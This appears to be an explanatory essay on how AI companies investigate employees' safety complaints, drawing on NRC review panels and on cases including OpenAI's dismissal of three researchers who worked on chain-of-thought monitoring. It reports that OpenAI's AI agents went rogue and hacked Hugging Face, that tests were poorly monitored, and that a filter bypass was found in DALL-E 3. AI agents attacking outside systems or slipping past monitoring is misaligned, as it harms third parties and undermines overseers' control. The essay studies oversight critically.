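Unlike Third Opinion's experts, outside evaluators can see confidential material. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from the non-profit METR "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in some categories, such as the internal designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

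METR has also investigated a failure at OpenAI, where hundreds of the company's AI agents worked together that summer to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed METR a limited inquiry, and an executive wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. A researcher on the project objected internally that METR would get too little access. METR still produced a report on how the agents had gone rogue, so outsiders can learn a good deal from logs even under restrictions.

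These arrangements cover safety assessments and incidents, so a company would have to agree separately to let METR examine an employee's complaint. The company would also need written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a case linked to their contact with someone working with METR.

### A team for the skipped test

Suppose the engineer files a confidential report and the company appoints a panel of three. One member should know how to design and interpret biological tests. Another should understand how the company trains its models and be able to judge how far the new model differs from its predecessor. The chair must be senior enough to get records from a reluctant research director, but doesn't have to be a scientist. A compliance officer can run the case and keep it on schedule.

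The engineer should be able to propose a panel member, as NRC employees can. But naming a close friend could reveal who filed the report. The handler who knows the engineer's identity could add the name to a longer list, or pass on only the skills the engineer thinks the panel needs.

The company should exclude from the panel the team lead, the research director who approved the launch, and anyone who reports to either. It should also exclude the executive in charge of the framework if that person signed the exception, which at Anthropic would rule out the Responsible Scaling Officer. The engineer gives evidence but doesn't sit on the panel. The company probably can't exclude everyone who holds shares, since many employees do, but it can exclude people whose bonuses depend on this launch and require the others to declare their interests.

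The panel then has to decide which questions to ask. Architzel's objection to the NRC's review applies here too, because a team can focus on compliance and lose sight of the danger. The panel needs to answer three questions separately.

| Question | Records the panel needs |
|---|---|
| Did the launch break a rule? | The framework in force that day, any written exception, and the launch record with its edit history |
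| Did the team judge the risk badly, given what it knew? | The predecessor's test results, a list of changes to the model and its training data, and messages about the decision |
| Is the model dangerous? | Access to both models, and the result of the missing test |

A launch that fell within the exception for minor updates may still have rested on poor judgement. Neither a reassuring nor an alarming test result would prove how well the team judged, because luck may have affected the result.

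People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the outcome. The panel members could therefore write down their view of the team's judgement before they see the result of the missing test. Whether the team lead skipped the test on purpose is a question for the misconduct investigators. Keeping that question out of the panel's review may make the team's colleagues more willing to explain their technical reasoning to the panel.

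### Objections to using a panel

The NRC's record suggests that panels are slow. If the engineer had filed on 2 March 2026, a panel that took 135 business days would have reported in mid-September, and the company might have replaced the model by then. Under the NRC's new goals, the panel would have reported between 17 and 31 March. An AI company could probably meet those goals if it released the panel members from their other work, since the disputed records are few and already digital. It could also run the test or pause sales without a panel.

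Ranking cases by importance also saves time, but the ranking can rest on the claim in dispute. Suppose an engineer disputes a team lead's claim that a new model is a minor update. If the person ranking the complaint accepts that claim, the complaint gets a low priority. The first ranking should therefore assume that the engineer is right about the facts.

The NRC usually fills its panels with its own staff, choosing people who are independent of the disputed decision. A large AI developer can often find such people in another department. A small one may not be able to, and will need outsiders for at least part of the work. Those outsiders may be scarce, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, whereas nuclear engineering has universities, national laboratories and a large regulator. But some of the work doesn't require knowing how the company built the model. A biosecurity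 specialist, for example, can judge without that knowledge whether the model's answers would help a novice make a weapon. Comparing the two models is harder to give to an outsider.

Confidentiality is part of that difficulty. Under Anthropic's terms, METR's staff might not be allowed to see the architectures, which they might need to check the claim that the two models are nearly identical. They could still give both models the same biological questions and compare the answers. Substantially different answers would cast doubt on the team lead's explanation, whatever the architectures looked like. Similar answers would be less conclusive, because the questions might miss the one ability that had changed. An insider with full access could then examine the architectures and tell the outside members only whether they differ in ways that matter.

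Restrictions on publication are easier to accept, because the engineer and the board need the findings more than the public does. The company could give both of them the full conclusions and publish a redacted version. But a manager whose decision is under review should not choose the redactions, though this can happen at the NRC. The panel could check the public version and add a note if the redactions make it misleading.

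## What happened to employees who complained inside AI companies

The NRC releases some of its closed cases to the public, but outsiders learn about complaints inside AI companies mostly from the employees who complained, company spokespeople and journalists, each of whom knows only part of the story. To understand a case, readers need to know what the employee reported and to whom, how fast the company answered, whether it knew who was complaining, who investigated and with what expertise, what the lawyers did, and how it ended. Several of these facts are usually not public.

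### Lemoine, Jones and Aschenbrenner

In spring 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told executives under his own name that the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, was sentient. Google said a team that included ethicists and technologists reviewed the claim and told him the evidence did not support it. Lemoine then gave documents to a US senator's office and invited a lawyer to represent the chatbot. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

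Google's reviewers rejected Blake Lemoine's claim that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They were probably right, since most AI researchers outside Google also rejected the claim, but Lemoine did not accept their conclusion. An outside reviewer might not have persuaded him either, but he would have had less reason to distrust one than reviewers who worked for the company that had built the system.

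In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, told the company that he had found a way past the safety filters of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator used in one of Microsoft's products. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and by his account Microsoft's legal department had him take it down without explaining why. Both companies said his technique did not bypass their filters. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the US Federal Trade Commission, saying that the product still produced violent and sexual images. Within days of CNBC's report on those letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that had produced such images.

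Microsoft may have blocked the prompts because Jones was right about them or because it wanted to end the bad publicity. Either way, someone could have checked his claims in December by entering the same prompts into the product and looking at the images.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024, after an internal investigation, OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his firing.

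The alleged leak was a planning document about safety that Aschenbrenner had sent to outside researchers. OpenAI objected that it revealed the company's planning timeline for advanced AI. Aschenbrenner responded that OpenAI had published a four-year timeline months earlier, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. An investigator could check this by comparing the two documents. According to *openai 8 the right to warn*, OpenAI also objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that advanced AI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner says such conversations were normal at the company.

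He also says that before his dismissal a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board briefly removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. If this is accurate, the questions went well beyond whether the timeline in the document was confidential, and his answers could have shown which side he took in the dispute over Altman's removal.

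Another OpenAI investigation, into Altman's conduct, had ended weeks earlier with his return to the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information confidentially with those investigators. An employee with evidence against Altman would therefore have had to give it under their own name while he was chief executive.

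### An executive's dismissal and a lawsuit

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the executive who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and had told colleagues that the company's safeguards against sexual material involving children were too weak. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation false.

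Here the alleged misconduct is unrelated to the concern, so an investigator could examine them separately. Someone would have to interview the colleague and any witnesses about the alleged discrimination, and someone else would have to test the safeguards. Neither the dismissal nor a finding that the allegation was false would show whether the safeguards worked.

Devin Kim sued xAI in June 2026. The lawsuit could reveal more than a press statement would, because each side in an American civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. xAI has published no whistleblowing policy, so court evidence would be one of the few ways for outsiders to learn how it treats its staff. But a plaintiff's complaint contains only allegations, legal privilege can keep the most revealing messages secret, and many cases settle before anyone testifies.

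### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Months before OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, they were told that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

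The employees did not try to hide who they were, and they got a reply. But there seems to have been no one to examine their claim who did not also have a release date to meet. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Emails to executives may never reach those channels, though an executive could forward them to the compliance team.

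Some evidence supports the two employees' warning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. However, people who build a monitor after an attack already know what the attack looked like, and somebody would still have had to read the alert and stop the test.

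Five people familiar with the matter told The Indian Express that OpenAI staff had been raising concerns internally about the company's overall security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Both accounts may be right, since the company could have neglected security for years before taking it seriously.

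### How a leak inquiry reached three safety researchers

In the best-documented case at an AI company, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety and had criticised the direction of AI development, and the lawmakers who later took up their case called them "apparent whistleblowers". But OpenAI had been investigating the researchers over a suspected leak, not investigating a complaint they had filed.

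They were concerned about the chain of thought, the working notes that some AI models write before they answer. People can read these notes to see what a model is planning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of a paper that urged developers to preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author. By summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down.

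According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by Hindustan Times, Balesni raised the matter openly in a Slack channel with two dozen staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He posted a link to a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, that opposed such designs. In August Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent it to Greenblatt, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

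Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source. Its security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three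 had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

A week is enough time to read the messages left on three phones, but not much time to work out whether a proposal with its secrets removed still revealed a confidential design, who had authorised each conversation, and what the board member and the executive had known. The first question is technical, so the security team would have needed help from a researcher who understood the designs and had not taken sides in the argument over them. It is unclear whether the team had such help, or what part OpenAI's lawyers played.

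### The disputed reasons

All three researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what sensitive information they had mishandled. Their accounts of what managers told them come from their posts on X, their letter and their statements to the Journal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
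| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened one sensitive message by accident |

Korbak and Balesni add that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

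OpenAI described the dismissals in more general terms, telling Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* reports this statement. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, reports the company's further claims that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI told the Journal that nobody had approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

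OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's inbox. Wang says she reported the mistake to the executive within minutes. If OpenAI believed her, its only complaint would be about an accident she had reported herself. So either the company doesn't believe her account of that email, or it holds something else against her.

The disappearing messages are weaker evidence than they may have seemed in the interview room. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and the strength of the evidence depends on whether he is right. Suppose 100 employees exchange messages with outside researchers, five of them leak secrets, and four of those five use disappearing messages. If 48 of the 95 innocent employees also use them, then four of the 52 users, or 8 per cent, are leakers, which is only slightly more than the 5 per cent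 in the whole group. If only five innocent employees use them, then four of the nine users, or 44 per cent, are leakers. OpenAI could have estimated how common the setting was by asking the other people it interviewed whether they used it.

A better argument against the setting, which applies even to people who leaked nothing, is that a company needs a record of what its staff told outside investigators. Korbak was handling a sensitive inquiry into a serious accident, and deleted messages can neither provide that record nor clear him. But a company should clearly tell staff to keep records before dismissing anyone for not doing so, particularly if, as Korbak says, other people in the industry use the same setting.

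### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The three no longer worked at OpenAI, but the first two bodies can also receive safety concerns under its policy, so the letter is the closest thing in the case to an internal report.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the Astra story and point out that it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry. They also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which some colleagues apparently believed they had shared. They say nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

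If the memo played any part in the decision, that was a serious failure of procedure. A suspected leaker should get a chance to respond, like the team lead in the skipped-test example. OpenAI could easily have ended the rumour by saying that the memo played no part, if that was true.

Most of the letter is about the future, and the researchers don't ask for their jobs back. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups.

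OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company had already told staff in an internal memo that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

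OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear, while the researchers say the rules were still taking shape. Both claims could be true, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no settled rule on what its contact may tell an auditor while both are trying to understand an attack. In that case, much ordinary cooperation would look like misconduct under the general rule.

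The researchers say OpenAI wanted to be rid of them. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Wang had signed a petition that summer asking for a slower pace of AI development, but so had nearly 400 other OpenAI employees, by the petition's count, so signing can't have been enough to get someone fired. The security team also interviewed people besides these three. OpenAI may have fired these three because of misconduct, or because they were more prominent and persistent than the rest.

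*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) criticizes OpenAI most forcefully. Two days before the dismissals, the company's president had signed a White House accord that committed developers to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch, Turner and Scorah write that OpenAI "promised to share information with evaluators" and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. A company can promise evaluators access without letting each employee decide what evaluators may see, but it then has to tell employees where the limits are, which is what the researchers had asked for. Their fear that OpenAI would drop outside evaluators has not come true so far, since the company later announced the results of a pilot with METR and Redwood.

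On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also requested answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They noted that an August reply from OpenAI to Casar had left out the two employees' warnings about poorly monitored tests.

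As members of the minority, the Democrats could only ask OpenAI for information. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that they will gain the power to subpoena when they take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the documents that OpenAI has kept private, though it might choose other targets first.

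### Keeping leak inquiries apart from safety concerns

The alleged bugging at OpenAI illustrates why a company has to be able to investigate leaks. OpenAI's model designs are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. If raising a safety concern exempted an employee from investigation, someone planning to steal those designs could file a complaint first to protect themselves.

A leak about safety casts suspicion on employees who have complained about safety. The Information's story concerned designs that make models harder to monitor. Anyone at OpenAI who had warned about such designs knew the subject and appeared to have a motive, so even an honest investigator would put them near the top of the list of suspects. The engineer in the skipped-test example would face the same suspicion if a newspaper reported that the company had launched a model without a biological test. Eight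 people could open the launch records, but only the engineer had asked about the missing test.

Suppose the security team wants to question all eight. It needs to know whether any of them has an open complaint, because questioning that person carries a risk of retaliation. But if the hotline's handlers give the team a name, they break the engineer's confidentiality. The team could send the handlers its whole list before the interviews begin. If anyone on the list has complained, the handlers ask for an independent reviewer to oversee the inquiry into all eight, without giving a name or a reason. They should also occasionally ask for a reviewer when nobody has complained, so that a request doesn't reveal that someone has.

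This doesn't work for an anonymous report, because the handlers don't know who wrote it. For leaks that concern safety, the simplest rule would be to always appoint an independent reviewer. That would add a few days and some lawyers' fees to an inquiry that may end careers.

The engineer's phone may hold a draft of the complaint, messages to a lawyer, or a conversation with a group such as AIWI. An investigator looking for a leak to one journalist doesn't need any of these. The request to search the phone should therefore name the contact and the dates, and someone outside the security team should read the messages and pass on only those that match. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators asked for chats with one particular person, which is much better than a general search. Even so, an employee who has to unlock a personal phone in front of a security officer is in no position to negotiate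 what gets searched, because refusing would look like guilt.

A company should also keep the parties to a disagreement from judging a misconduct allegation against one of them. Korbak was the researcher who had objected to the limits on METR's access, which was a legitimate disagreement. Neither side should have had a say in whether his contacts with METR were misconduct, and it is not clear who did. Debevoise's advice to involve lawyers before acting against a complainant applies here too.

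Written reasons would have helped both sides. If OpenAI had told each researcher what information they were accused of disclosing, to whom, and which rule this broke, the researchers could have answered the charge or would have found it harder to call it a pretext. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal in public. Those reasons apply less to a private letter to the person dismissed, though a lawyer might worry that a future opponent could quote it.

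An inquiry into an employee should not end work on the concern they raised. If a company dismisses an engineer for leaking, the model is still on sale without a biological test. The company should give the report to a new owner the same day and tell the board who that is. OpenAI's public agreement with the three researchers' recommendations is a partial step towards this. It would mean more if the company also announced who had taken over their work on monitoring and whether any planned design had changed as a result.

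### What the private evidence could settle

Outsiders can't tell which of the two accounts is true, but much of the commentary has taken a side. According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of the company's record with people such as Aschenbrenner. That record is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it isn't proof of what three other people did two years later.

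Several of the disputed facts should be recorded in OpenAI's systems. If anyone sent a message authorising Balesni to talk to Greenblatt, it should be there. Wang's requests to IT and her note to the executive should be dated. An outside reviewer with access to these files could compare the version of the proposal that Greenblatt received with the secrets OpenAI wanted to protect. The reviewer could probably settle most of the disputed facts within days, and could publish the findings without revealing how any model works.

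The case would be harder to judge if the files showed that Balesni once sent a detail he should have removed. OpenAI would then have had a real violation, but it might have overlooked the same mistake by someone who caused less trouble. The legal test for retaliation is whether the company would have done the same anyway. A reviewer would need to know how OpenAI had treated other people who made similar mistakes, and that information would be in personnel files, not on the researchers' phones.

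The effect on other employees is also uncertain. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he had an interest in giving it, but at least some employees probably do feel that way. Before the dismissals, he had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi noticed that current employees had not commented on the case. They may be afraid, respecting their colleagues' privacy, or following instructions from the company's lawyers. An anonymous survey of safety staff, repeated after six months, would be better evidence than these impressions.

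### Cases that never become public

These cases became known because something went wrong, or someone thought it had. If a company answers an engineer's complaint within two days, runs the missing test, fixes the launch procedure and does not harm the engineer's career, nobody has a reason to call a journalist. The engineer's confidentiality agreement may also forbid it, and the company may not want to publicize that it skipped the test.

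The resulting distortion can be large. In a hypothetical year, AI companies receive 100 serious safety complaints and handle 90 well. One of those 90 becomes public, along with five of the ten handled badly. A reader of the news would see six cases, five of them bad, and conclude that companies mishandle more than 80 per cent of complaints, when the true figure is 10 per cent. If different shares of complaints became public, the same six cases could appear when the true figure was 70 per cent.

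Some badly handled complaints also stay hidden, because an employee who suffers retaliation may sign a settlement, need a reference, or never find out why a promotion went to someone else. Researchers such as Korbak and Balesni had professional reputations and a public audience before they lost their jobs, while a contractor who complains about the data they label has neither. The public failures therefore probably over-represent well-known people at well-known companies.

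AIWI keeps a collection of AI whistleblower cases and has found that most of the people in it complained internally first. This makes it harder to argue that AI whistleblowers go to the press without giving their employers a chance. The collection can't be used to estimate how often internal complaints fail, because people whose complaints succeeded would have had little reason to go further and so would rarely appear in it. That estimate would require following everyone who complained inside a company in a given year, and only the companies have a list of those people.
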